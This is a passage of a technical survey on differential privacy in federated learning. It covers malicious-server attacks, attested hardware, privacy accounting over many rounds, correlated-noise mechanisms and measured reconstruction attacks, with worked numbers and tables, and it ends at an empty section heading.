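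Boenisch and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs, but with much less noise. In their main image tests, the total noise had σ = 0.1 with C = 1 and 100 clients, so the isolated client added about 0.01. Even if all 100 clients had added their shares, ε would have been at least 92 for one round (with δ = 10^−5). With a total of 3.73, each client's share would have been about 37 times as large. The experiments therefore show how little the real client's own share protects it when the overall guarantee is already weak, but not that photographs would be recognisable at ε = 1.

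Their server also used an attack called trap weights, which changed the model's first layer so that each neuron responded to few images. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then often gave a noisy copy of one image. Some images appeared in up to 70 of the 1,000 neurons, so the server grouped similar copies and averaged them, which removed part of the noise. The attack also worked on text, where the server matched each noisy result to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary.

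Clipping protected some images less than others. It limits the length of a whole layer's gradient, so a neuron can keep a large gradient if the others in its layer have small ones. Boenisch and colleagues exploited this by adding an output class that never occurs in the data and connecting it strongly to only a few neurons, which made the images recovered from those neurons clearer.

The attack gets weaker as more real clients join, because their images overlap in the same neurons. The test of this used 50 clients per round, with 20 images each.

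| Real clients among the 50 | Target's images the server could separate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The first figure comes from their table of results, while their text gives it as 95%.

The server must fill almost every place in the round with fake clients, which costs money but is feasible. Boenisch and colleagues cite a project in which Google researchers added 189 fake devices to the training of the company's Android keyboard, Gboard. The server can also attack one client in only a few rounds and train normally in the others, so the finished model shows no sign of the attack.

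### Altered and inconsistent models

A server can also isolate a client without using fake clients. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends most clients a model that produces zero gradients and sends the target a normal one. This defeats secure aggregation used alone, but not distributed noise. Boenisch and colleagues note that the other clients are honest and still add their shares, so the full noise of 3.73 still hides the target.

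The differential privacy guarantee still holds if the server alters the model for every client, because each client clips whatever gradient the model produces and differential privacy places no condition on the model. The guarantee fails only if the server removes the noise, as it does by using fake clients.

Hartmann and West's clients can also check whether the server sends them all the same model. They request a short fingerprint of the model several times through Tor and stop if the answers differ. The server cannot tell which requests come from the same client, so it can't consistently give one client a special model. The check would not detect an altered model sent to everyone.

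In all these cases the clients also rely on their own software to clip correctly and add the noise. The company that runs the server often supplies that software, so Boenisch and colleagues recommend that it be open source.

### Verified noise and several servers

A protocol could require clients to prove cryptographically that they added the right amount of noise, without revealing the noise itself. This does not stop a server that controls fake clients. The fake clients can add the required noise and pass the check, and the server can still subtract that noise because it generated it. The protection therefore has to come from noise the server does not know.

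Several servers under separate control could supply the noise. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), each server draws discrete Gaussian noise with half the required variance, so two servers together supply enough. Each server splits its noise into secret shares so that no other server sees the values. A dishonest server might draw very large noise to ruin the model. To check for this, another server adds its own noise to the first server's, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of the sum with the expected one, while the individual values stay hidden. Each server still knows its own noise, so the clients have to trust that enough of the servers do not collude.

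Ideally, the parties would generate the noise jointly, so that none of them knew any of it. Cryptographers have protocols for this, but *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* reports that they are too slow for federated learning, even when every party follows the rules. Boenisch and colleagues similarly concluded that such protocols would need too much traffic for long gradients. They advise clients who don't trust the server to add noise locally or not take part.

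### Noise inside attested hardware

Trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the machine's operator, make it possible to add the noise centrally again. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the program's code. A client can then send its data to a particular program that clips the data, sums it with other clients' data and adds noise before releasing anything.

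In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, a phone checks a public log for the exact program that may process its data, then encrypts the data. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to that program. Anyone can read the program and check how it adds noise.

Fake clients no longer reduce the noise, because the program adds the full 3.73 to the total even if the operator surrounds one client with 999 fakes. But an operator who supplies all the other data already knows who took part and wants to know what the remaining client sent. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines privacy in terms of replacing a client's data, which requires noise of 7.46 for the same ε.

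The hardware has to prevent the operator from running the same calculation twice. Each run draws fresh noise, so averaging 100 results for the same sum would reduce the noise from 3.73 to 0.37. Daly and colleagues prevent this by having the key service record what each program has released. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then publish the round 200 model again with different noise.

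Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, have clients guard against the same trick. In every round, a random group of clients checks that the hardware is continuing from the latest state and not from an old copy. Because the group is random, a server with many fake clients cannot count on it containing only fakes. With suitable settings, the server's chance of getting a false state approved falls to about one in a hundred million.

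The program is also not completely isolated from the machine it runs on. Bell-Clark and colleagues found that an insider at Google could learn about a client from the lengths of encrypted messages. In their example, a query counts phones by app and operating system, and several protected machines each count part of the data. The insider fills one machine with fake Android records and one real record. If the real record belongs to a group already present, the machine sends an encrypted message of 190 bytes. If it is from an iPhone, the machine adds a group and the message is 217 bytes. The final noise does not prevent this leak, because the leak occurs before the program adds the noise.

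They fixed this by adding a random amount of padding to each message, with its own differential privacy guarantee. They also propose randomizing when a program requests more memory, which is another visible event. Leaks through message timing and memory access patterns remain open problems.

Cryptography can limit the damage if the hardware fails. In the protocol of Gascón and Raykova, phones encrypt their values so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. Small committees of phones then help the server decrypt only the noisy total. If the protocol ran inside the hardware, an attacker who broke in would still not find any individual values.

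### Deployments up to 2026

Google has used all three arrangements. Its Spanish keyboard model used central noise in 2022, with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10^−10, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, so users had to trust the server to add it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) named verifying such server-side guarantees as one of the field's main open problems.

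Smart Text Selection, the first system with distributed noise, used 12 bits per parameter. Its ε was in the hundreds, so its privacy guarantee was weak, and the guarantee held only against an honest-but-curious server. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledged that a malicious server might bypass it by using fake clients or by interfering when phones exchange the keys for their masks.

Gboard formerly used local noise to discover new words that people type. Google replaced this with a system that adds noise in protected hardware and covers more than 900 languages (InfoQ, 2025). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes another such system, which Google uses to study how people use generative AI features.

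At the end of 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described model training in such hardware as a promising next step and called the cryptographic version of distributed noise fragile and resource-intensive. By September 2026, Gboard was training models in this hardware, so its users had to trust the makers of the processors and whoever inspects the published code instead of the server's operator.

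## Noise over many rounds

Noise that hides a client's contribution to one sum may not be enough over a hundred rounds, because the noise is drawn anew each round and the server can reduce it by averaging across rounds.

### Least squares with noisy sums

Suppose again that every client's gradient stays the same and that the server knows the participation matrix P. Each entry of each round's sum now contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, so the server receives

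G̃ = PX + Z

where Z holds the noise. Its least-squares estimate is

X̂ = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀG̃ = X + (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀZ

which is correct on average. For any one entry of the gradients, the covariance matrix of the clients' errors is

σ²(PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀP(PᵀP)⁻¹ = σ²(PᵀP)⁻¹

and the diagonal of this matrix gives the variance of the error for each client.

In So and colleagues' example with three rounds and the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, PᵀP has 2s on the diagonal, because each client took part twice, and 1s elsewhere, because each pair appeared together once. Its inverse has ¾ on the diagonal, so the estimate of x_1 has variance 0.75σ² in each entry. The formula (y_1 − y_2 + y_3)/2 gives the same variance, since it contains three independent noise terms, each multiplied by ½ or −½.

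For the values 7, 12 and 5 and a clipping bound of 12, a single round needed noise with σ = 44.8 to achieve ε = 1. If the noise in the three rounds is 37, −20 and 11, the server receives 56, −3 and 23 and estimates client 1's value as 41 instead of 7.

A server that already has the gradients of clients 2 and 3 can estimate x_1 more accurately. It subtracts them from y_1 and y_3, which leaves two noisy copies of x_1 whose average has variance 0.5σ². In general, if a client takes part k times, a server that has the other clients' gradients gets k noisy copies and an error variance of σ²/k. Least squares without those gradients cannot achieve a lower variance.

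Repeating the rounds reduces the effect of the noise. If the server runs the same three rounds m times, PᵀP becomes m times as large and the variance falls to 0.75σ²/m. In the example, the typical error is 39 after three rounds and 3.9 after 300.

### Noise in the exponential example

In the exponential example with two clients, the exact sums gave the server a + b = 10.107 and 1/a + 1/b = 0.5032. Solving these two equations gives a = 2.718 and b = 7.389, whose logarithms are the private numbers 1 and 2.

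Suppose that noise changes what the server has to 9 and 0.45. Dividing one by the other gives ab = 20, and the equation

t² − 9t + 20 = 0

has the roots 4 and 5. The server concludes that the private numbers are 1.39 and 1.61. With slightly more noise, it might have 8.9 and 0.445. The quotient is still 20, but t² − 8.9t + 20 = 0 has no real solution. For any positive a and b, the product of a + b and 1/a + 1/b is at least 4. The exact values give 5.09, the first noisy pair gives 4.05 and the second 3.96, which no pair of clients could have produced.

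Clipping changes these sums even before anyone adds noise. With C = 1, the gradients 1.718 and 6.389 at w = 1 both shrink to 1, so their sum is 2 instead of 8.107. The gradients at w = −1 are shorter than 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. Clipping alone would not have protected the clients, however. With a learning rate of 0.5, the server's two models were −1 and −0.63. Neither client's gradient is longer than 1 at either model, so the server can still recover both clients' numbers from the exact sums.

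The wrong roots show that the calculation is unstable, but they do not prove that the clients have any privacy. In both noisy cases the quotient is 20, and its logarithm, 2.996, is almost exactly the sum of the two private numbers. A server could also average over repeated rounds, or test candidate numbers instead of solving for them. Noise with σ = 1 in both rounds is enough to cause errors of this size, yet it provides only a weak privacy guarantee, ε = 6.6 (with C = 1 and δ = 10^−5).

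### What a hundred rounds cost

A privacy guarantee for many rounds has to hold however the results of those rounds are combined. Hartmann and West refer to composition theorems for this but do not work out the step. With these theorems, the privacy of several releases together can be calculated from the privacy of each one.

The membership test shows what such a theorem must account for. Suppose the server knows everyone else's gradients and the exact gradients u_1, ..., u_k that client i would have sent in k rounds. It runs the test on each round and adds up the results. If the client took part, the total is ‖u_1‖² + ... + ‖u_k‖² on average, and if not, it is zero. The standard deviation is σ times the square root of that same sum, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

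√(‖u_1‖² + ... + ‖u_k‖²) / σ ≤ √k · C/σ

The gradients can differ from round to round as training changes the model. This makes it much harder to separate the clients' gradients by linear algebra, but it does not hinder this test, because the server knows each model it sent out and can compute a candidate's gradient for it.

Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe composition in matching terms. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. One noisy sum has μ = C/σ, and several releases together have

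μ = √(μ_1² + μ_2² + ... + μ_k²)

For k rounds with equal noise, this is √k · C/σ, which equals the server's signal-to-noise ratio when its gradients all have length C. The composition limit is therefore tight, because a real test reaches it.

The rule also holds when each round depends on earlier ones. In training, a client's first gradient affects the next model, which affects every client's later gradients. Pillutla and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise this feedback does not weaken the guarantee. The later models depend on the first gradient only through the noisy sum, which the guarantee already covers.

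The table compares one round with 100 for σ = 3.73, C = 1 and δ = 10^−5.

| | 1 round | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio μ | 0.27 | 2.68 |
| ε | 1 | 14.4 |
| Accuracy of the membership test at even odds | 55% | 91% |
| Present clients identified when 1% of absent ones are accused | 2.0% | 64% |
| Highest chance of picking the right one of 10,000 candidates | 0.028% | 15% |

To keep ε at 1 for all 100 rounds together, the noise in each round has to grow by a factor of √100, from 3.73 to 37.3. Hiding which of two datasets a client used requires noise of 74.6 in each round.

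### Keeping the accounts

A system's privacy budget is the total ε and δ it allows over all of training. Different ways of adding up the privacy loss from each round give very different totals for the same noise.

The simplest theorem adds the ε and δ of every round. It holds for any kind of noise, but it would put the 100 rounds at ε = 100 and δ = 0.001. Dwork and Roth's textbook gives another, known as advanced composition, in which the total is

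ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

for a small extra probability δ′. For 100 rounds with ε = 0.1 each and δ′ = 10^−5, this is 5.9 instead of 10. At ε = 1 per round it is about 220, which is worse than simple addition.

Both theorems lose precision because they reduce each round to one pair (ε, δ) before combining the rounds. Newer methods keep more information about each round and convert to ε and δ only at the end. Kairouz and colleagues use concentrated differential privacy, which bounds a whole family of Rényi divergences with a single number ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is C²/(2σ²) per round, and the values for all rounds simply add up. The final ε is at most

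ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

and they also give a tighter conversion that a computer can evaluate.

| Method, for 100 rounds with σ = 3.73 | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up ε and δ | 100 | 10^−3 |
| Concentrated privacy, simple conversion | 16.5 | 10^−5 |
| Concentrated privacy, tighter conversion | 15.4 | 10^−5 |
| Exact calculation for Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 10^−5 |

The choice of method affects the model as well as the reported figure. A designer who used simple addition to reach a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5 would give each round ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^−7. That requires noise of about 360 per round, roughly ten times the 37.3 needed.

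The number k counts the rounds in which one client takes part, not all the rounds of training. If a server picks 10,000 of 10 million phones at random in each of 2,000 rounds, a phone takes part twice on average, but the busiest phone is likely to take part about 13 times. The guarantee has to hold for that phone too, which requires σ = 3.73 · √13 = 13.4. If every phone stops after taking part twice, σ = 5.3 is enough.

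### Why random sampling does not help against the server

Many published values of ε for private training are much lower than composition alone would give, because the analysis also counts the random choice of participants. Suppose each client takes part in a round with probability p and the observer cannot see who did. A particular client then had no influence on the sum with probability 1 − p. If the noise alone would let an output be e^ε times as likely with the client as without it, the factor falls to 1 + p(e^ε − 1), so the guarantee becomes

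ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1))

with δ′ = pδ. For p = 0.001 and ε = 1, ε′ is only 0.0017. This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling.

The reduction in ε from sampling depends on the observer not knowing who took part. The server usually does know, so the list of participants is part of the output that differential privacy covers. A client on the list no longer has a probability 1 − p of having had no influence, so the factor is e^ε again. Sampling still reduces δ to pδ, because most clients are not on the list and reveal nothing in that round, but only the noise protects those that took part.

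Differential privacy is also harder to guarantee when the list of participating clients is visible. If D contains a client and D′ does not, a list naming that client is impossible under D′, so no finite ε is enough on its own and δ must be at least p. The usual remedy is to compare D with a version in which the client still appears on the list but sends zeros, which Pillutla and colleagues call zero-out adjacency. The guarantee then hides what a client sent, but not that it took part.

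Pillutla and colleagues consider amplification infeasible in federated learning on phones for a different reason. A phone is available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so nobody can ensure that each round's participants are a uniformly random sample. They also criticise the common practice in central training research of calculating ε for random sampling but training on shuffled batches of fixed size, which give a different level of privacy.

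Sampling does help against the server if the server cannot see what was sampled. For example, a hospital can secretly pick a random 1% of its records for each round. This strengthens the protection of individual records even though the server knows that the hospital took part. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a cryptographic version, where clients split their data into secret shares and the protocol shuffles the shares before forming batches.

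### Letting later noise cancel earlier noise

Without amplification, designers can still reduce the damage that noise does to the model. Suppose training takes 100 rounds and each client joins only one. Noise of 3.73 per round then gives every client ε = 1. However, the final model depends on the total of all 100 sums, in which the independent noise has grown to 3.73 · √100 = 37.3. If the server needed only that total, noise of 3.73 would be enough, because no client can change the total by more than C. But the server needs a running total after every round to compute the next model.

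Correlated noise exploits this gap. Let A be the 100 × 100 matrix with 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it. If the rows of G are the exact sums, the rows of AG are the running totals. A matrix-factorization mechanism writes A as a product BS, adds independent noise Z to SG, and multiplies the result by B:

B(SG + Z) = AG + BZ = A(G + S⁻¹Z)

The factorization thus applies to the matrix that computes running totals, not to the clients' data. As the right-hand side shows, this is equivalent to adding the noise S⁻¹Z to the rounds' sums, so the noise in one round depends on the noise in earlier ones. Training with such noise is also called DP-FTRL, after the optimization method follow-the-regularized-leader.

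Pillutla and colleagues explain the idea with a simple family of matrices in which the noise in round t is

z_t − λz_(t−1)

for some λ between 0 and 1. After t rounds, the noise in the running total is

z_t + (1 − λ)(z_1 + ... + z_(t−1))

With λ = 0.9, each round removes nine tenths of the noise that the previous round added.

The price is that z has to be larger. A server that knows λ can add to each noisy sum λ times the previous one, λ² times the one before that, and so on. The old noise then cancels and only z_t remains, along with a weighted total of the exact sums. A client that took part once appears in this combination with weight 1 in its own round, λ in the next, λ² in the one after, and so on. The server thus gets several looks at the same gradient, and the combined signal is stronger by a factor of

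√(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + ...)

which is 2.29 for λ = 0.9. The standard deviation of z therefore has to rise from 3.73 to 8.56.

The tradeoff is still worthwhile. The table shows the noise for 100 rounds when each client participates once and ε = 1. In the last row, B and S are both the matrix square root of A, and this choice spreads the cancellation over many rounds.

| Noise | In the sum of a late round | In the total after 100 rounds |
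|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.7 | 37.3 |
| λ = 0.9 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Square root of A | 6.7 | 9.4 |

Each round's sum becomes noisier, but the running totals, which determine the model, become much more precise. The advantage over independent noise grows with the number of rounds, n. The variance of the noise in the total grows in proportion to n for independent noise, to √n for the simple family with the best λ, and to a power of log n for the best factorizations.

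In an experiment that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce, a small network learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. When ε was about 3 or higher, correlated noise without amplification gave higher accuracy than independent noise with amplification.

### Limits on repeat participation

Protecting clients that take part several times requires more noise, and with correlated noise the amount depends on when they take part. If two participations are close together, the server's weighted totals contain both gradients at nearly full weight, and the gradients can reinforce each other. If they are far apart, the first gradient has little weight left when the second is added.

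Mechanisms for repeated participation therefore set a minimum separation b. Each client records the last round it joined and stays out for the next b − 1 rounds. This suits phones, because none of them has to be online at a particular time, and each can enforce the rule itself. *Beyond Square Roots* (Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting sensitivity for matrices S whose diagonals are constant, with non-negative values that never increase away from the main diagonal. The worst case is a client that takes part as early and as often as the rule allows, so the sensitivity is C times the length of the sum of the columns of S for those rounds.

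For 100 rounds, with ε still 1 and λ still 0.9, this formula gives the following noise in the final total.

| Participation per client | Independent noise | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 37 | 12 |
| 5 times, at least 20 rounds apart | 83 | 30 |
| 5 times, possibly in a row | 83 | 56 |
| In every round | 373 | 489 |

The last row covers hospitals that train together from start to finish. Pillutla and colleagues prove that with no limit on participation, independent noise gives the smallest possible worst-case error in the running totals, so no choice of matrix would lower it.

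Random sampling and correlated noise can be combined if S is banded, meaning only its first b diagonals are non-zero. Pillutla and colleagues describe a scheme that divides the data into b blocks and takes each round's random sample from the next block in turn. The rounds in which a record can participate are then at least b apart and affect separate rows of SG, so the usual analysis of sampling applies to each. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) instead studies a sampling scheme based on minimum separation. Like any other gains from sampling, these disappear against a server that sees the participants.

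### Matrices that need less memory

Cancelling old noise requires access to it, and each round's noise has as many values as the model has parameters. For phones, Pillutla and colleagues recommend buffered linear Toeplitz matrices, which replace the full history of noise with a few running summaries. Five summaries are usually enough, and more than ten can make the results worse because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

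Much of the work in 2026 instead uses only the noise of the last few rounds. *DP-λCGD* (2026) uses only the previous round's noise, as in the simple family with λ. The program regenerates that noise from its seed instead of storing it, so training takes about as much memory as with independent noise.

An earlier method cuts the square-root rule off after a fixed number of rounds. This works well with a long memory but badly with a short one. Looking back one round, the rule sets λ to 0.5, and in the example with 100 rounds and one participation the final noise is 21.9, compared with 12.1 for λ = 0.9. Kalinin and colleagues replace the square root with an adjustable power γ. The noise in round t is then

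z_t − γz_(t−1) − (γ(1 − γ)/2) z_(t−2) − ...

up to the chosen cut-off. A γ of 0 gives independent noise, ½ gives the square-root rule, and 1 cancels the previous round's noise completely. With a short memory, the best value is usually much closer to 1 than to ½. They prove error bounds for repeated participation and report better accuracy than existing factorizations on two sets of photographs and one of film reviews.

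These methods choose the matrix that minimises the noise in the running totals, but the level of that noise does not perfectly predict how well the trained model performs. *DP-λCGD* describes this mismatch as a major open problem. Other uses need different matrices. For instance, *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts the approach to estimating an average that is updated as people keep contributing data.

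### Who remembers the earlier noise

The privacy guarantee holds even if the server knows the matrix S, so a system can publish it. The noise must stay secret from the server, and correlated noise makes that harder because someone must remember the old noise to subtract it.

When phones each add a share of the noise, the phones from the last round hold the noise values that the next round should cancel, but the minimum separation rule keeps those phones out of the next round. The server cannot do the cancelling instead, because it could then remove the noise from the sums it has already received. Hospitals that take part in every round could each store their own share. This would not help hide a whole hospital, but it could reduce the noise needed to protect single records, provided that each hospital waits at least b rounds before using a record again.

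For phones, a program running in attested hardware could store the noise from earlier rounds. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* instead uses correlated noise in a cryptographic protocol, with a public banded matrix that reduces communication and computation during training. This version does not rely on random sampling.

Regenerating old noise from seeds saves memory, but the stored seeds must also be kept secret, since anyone who obtains one can subtract the noise it produced. Pillutla and colleagues note that systems that discard their seeds for security cannot use this technique.

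## Measured protection, lost accuracy and the alternatives to noise

Unlike a privacy guarantee, an experiment covers only the attacks tested, but it can show how close real attackers come to the limits and how much the noise harms the model. Most of the recent experiments test reconstruction, usually with far less noise than a small ε requires.

### Reconstruction under noise

Bouros and Liavas tested several attacks, including their own, against Gaussian noise. They clipped each image's gradient to length 1, summed the gradients of 32 images and added the noise. For a three-layer network and CIFAR-10 photographs, some images were still recognisable at σ = 0.0046, when the noise was as long as the summed gradient. At σ = 0.0082, every attack gave poor results. For VGG-16, a much larger network, and ImageNet photographs, some images remained recognisable when the noise was 5.6 times as long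 as the gradient, although σ was only 0.0026.

These are tiny amounts of noise by the standards of differential privacy. For one image in a single release, with δ = 10^−5, σ = 0.0046 gives an ε of about 25,000 and σ = 0.0026 gives about 78,000. Reaching ε = 1 would take a σ 800 times as large as 0.0046.

The table compares these results with those of Hayes and colleagues, whose attack also searched for whole images. The middle column gives the accuracy of the fully informed membership test for Gaussian noise with the same ε.

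| ε | Membership test at even odds | Reconstruction without a shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | fails |
| 10 | 84% | fails |
| 100 to 1,000 | almost 100% | begins to work on handwritten digits |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | almost 100% | begins to work on CIFAR-10 |
| 25,000 | almost 100% | some of 32 summed CIFAR-10 images recognisable |
| 78,000 | almost 100% | some of 32 summed ImageNet images recognisable |

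Reconstruction without a shortlist therefore fails at values of ε far above those at which membership inference becomes nearly certain.

One result seems to contradict this. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious server that sets the model's weights so that different images activate different neurons. Despite Laplace noise at a stated ε of 10, the server recovered ImageNet photographs from batches of 32 with a PSNR of about 20 dB, which is a typical pixel error of about 10% of the full range.

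That ε of 10 probably does not hold for an image's whole gradient. If it did, and a photograph were equally likely to be any of a million dissimilar pictures, even a malicious server would have at most an e^10/1,000,000, or 2.2%, chance of recovering it. The noise may have been enough only for ε = 10 in each entry of the gradient separately, which is a much weaker guarantee when there are millions of entries.

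### Attackers with more knowledge or better methods

Attackers with a shortlist of candidates do much better. With Gaussian noise and ten equally likely candidates, an attacker's maximum chance of picking the right one rises from 16% at ε = 1 to 76% at ε = 10, and real attacks come close to this limit. An ε that protects an unknown photograph may therefore fail to protect a diagnosis, which has only a few possible values.

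Measured protection depends on the attack method as well as the attacker's knowledge. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compared defences on a version of the image classifier ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier. The table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10. The similarity scores are SSIM values, which equal 1 for identical images. The older attack adjusts an image until its gradient matches the observed one, while CI-Net uses a neural network to generate the image.

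| Defence | Test accuracy | Similarity, older attack | Similarity, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Setting the smallest 90% of entries to zero | 89.7% | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Dropping entries at random | 87.8% | 0.07 | 0.16 |

CI-Net recovered the images almost perfectly at σ = 0.001, a noise level that would have seemed sufficient to someone who had tried only the older attack. The main weakness of choosing the noise by experiment is that a later attack may need less information than the ones tested.

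### What the noise costs in accuracy

The table also shows that noise can lower accuracy while providing little formal protection. If σ is a multiple of the clipping bound, as in Ren and Zhang's theorems, σ = 0.004 gives a client's whole gradient an ε of about 32,000 in a single round. Accuracy still fell by six points, and by a similar amount on chest X-rays, from 91.2% to 85.0%.

Larger groups of clients do much better. In 2021, Kairouz and colleagues trained a model with about four million parameters to predict the next word in a dataset of posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. With 1,000 users per round and noise of 0.07 times the clipping bound, the model predicted 25.2% of words correctly, which was the target for a system where accuracy is the priority. However, this noise level gives an ε of about 170 (with δ = 10^−6) for a user who takes part just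 once.

They also tried noise of 0.5 and report an ε of about 10 against observers who cannot see who took part. A user takes part in about five of the 1,600 rounds on average, and the ε for that user would be about 31 against a server that knows which rounds those were.

If each round had included about 7,100 users instead of 1,000, noise of 0.5 would have affected the average update no more than noise of 0.07 did. The total population would also have to grow, or each user would take part more often and lose some of the added protection.

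### Many phones or a few hospitals

Kairouz and colleagues prove that, for a given level of privacy, the squared error in the sum is at most proportional to C²d, where d is the number of parameters. This bound does not depend on the number of clients, n, so the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The table gives the typical length of the noise in the average gradient for one round at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. No client's gradient is longer than 1.

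| Clients | 1,000 parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 746 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.37 |

Training can tolerate a noise vector somewhat longer than the gradient, because the noise changes direction from round to round and much of it averages out. But with five hospitals and a million parameters, the noise would be hundreds of times as long as the average gradient and would obscure it. Keeping ε at 1 over 100 rounds instead of one would make the noise another ten times longer.

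Hospitals can greatly reduce the noise in their average gradient by protecting individual patients instead of whole institutions. If five hospitals hold 10,000 records each and clip every record's gradient to length 1, the same noise is spread over 50,000 contributions. For a model with a million parameters, the noise in the average then has a length of only 0.075. This works only if the hospitals are willing to reveal facts about themselves, such as how their patients differ from those elsewhere.

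*Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (Vepakomma, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that private federated learning also breaks down when each client has only one record. This is true if clients take several training steps on that record or if each client adds enough noise to protect itself. But if clients take one step and use distributed noise, the sum over 10,000 clients is the same as a noisy gradient over a batch of 10,000 records.

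In their alternative, each client sends transformed, noisy features together with the exact target value, which they treat as non-sensitive. With a fitness tracker that predicts blood pressure, the server would therefore see every user's blood pressure.

### Noise that avoids the gradient's direction

Ren and Zhang propose a method called NODE that reduces accuracy less than ordinary noise does. Each client adds noise at right angles to its gradient g and scales the noise so that the noisy gradient g′ always makes the same angle with g. The designer sets the cosine of this angle, α. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

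On the chest X-rays, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.3%, while CI-Net's similarity score fell from 0.95 to 0.06. The method helps late in training, when the gradients shrink and ordinary fixed-size noise overwhelms them.

Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary Gaussian noise, under an assumption about the size of the gradients. This is wrong. Because the noise is at right angles to g and in fixed proportion to it,

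‖g‖ = α‖g′‖

If a client's gradient is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5 and the result has length 50. A server that receives this result and knows α can calculate the 5 exactly. It can also test any candidate u by checking whether u · g′ = ‖u‖², which is true for the client's gradient and almost never for a different one. The server can therefore tell two candidates apart with near certainty, which differential privacy with any useful ε and δ would prevent. NODE performs very well in reconstruction tests but gives no protection in a membership test on a single client's result.

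### Deployed budgets and the dispute over large ε

The guarantee for Google's Spanish keyboard model, with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10^−10, covered all the data from one device. The guarantee for Smart Text Selection also covered whole clients, but its ε was in the hundreds.

Researchers disagree about whether such values mean much. Sceptics point to the definition, which at ε = 8.9 allows a server that was 50% sure that a client took part to become 99.99% sure. At ε = 100, the factor e^ε has 44 digits, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

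One reply is that ε alone exaggerates the risk from Gaussian noise. For ε = 8.9 and δ = 10^−10, the signal-to-noise ratio in the membership test is about 1.32. If a client is equally likely to be present or absent, the test is right 75% of the time. A server that wrongly identifies 1% of absent clients as present correctly identifies 16% of those who are present. An attacker choosing among 10,000 candidates succeeds at most 0.8% of the time, far below the 73% given by the simple limit κe^ε. The very small δ accounts for part of the large ε, since the same noise has an ε of about 6.1 at δ = 10^−5.

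This reply doesn't work for values of ε in the hundreds. At ε = 100 and δ = 10^−5, the fully informed membership test is wrong about once in 15 million cases.

Defenders of such values also argue that real attackers know far less than the definition assumes. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of reconstruction and prefer to compare defences by the best result any known attack achieves for the same loss of accuracy. The reconstruction experiments support this view for photographs the attacker knows nothing about, but not for secrets with few possible values. CI-Net also shows how quickly a test based on known attacks can become outdated.

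The keyboard model's budget therefore still gives substantial formal protection. A budget in the hundreds protects a client only if the attacker lacks good candidates or knowledge of the other clients, and the guarantee ensures neither condition.

### Dropping or rounding entries

Clients can also send less information without adding noise. In gradient pruning, a client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero, which reduces accuracy only slightly because those entries affect the model least.

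Liu and colleagues found that pruning gradients protected images better than adding noise and did less harm to training. They ran four attacks on batches of four CIFAR-10 images. When clients pruned 90% of the gradient entries, the best attack had an average pixel error of 0.27 and the final training loss was 0.51. With noise of σ = 0.1, the best attack's error was lower, at 0.22, and the loss was higher, at 1.76. However, the ranking depends on which attacks researchers try. In Ren and Zhang's tests, CI-Net reconstructed images with a similarity of 0.85 to the originals despite 90% pruning.

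After pruning, the server sees the exact sum of the remaining entries. If it knows the other clients' gradients, it can prune and subtract them to get the last client's pruned gradient. It can then prune any candidate in the same way and check for an exact match, so pruning provides no protection against a fully informed membership test. Dropping entries at random has the same problem for the entries that survive. Rounding to fewer bits makes different gradients look alike only if they were already close. Gong and colleagues still recovered images from rounded and from pruned gradients.

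Pruning can undermine secure aggregation. If 100 clients each keep a random 1% of their gradient entries, each entry a client keeps has a 0.99^99, or 37%, chance of being kept by no one else and so appearing in the sum unmixed. Clients who keep their largest entries overlap more than this, but a client with unusual data overlaps less.

### A minimum number of contributors

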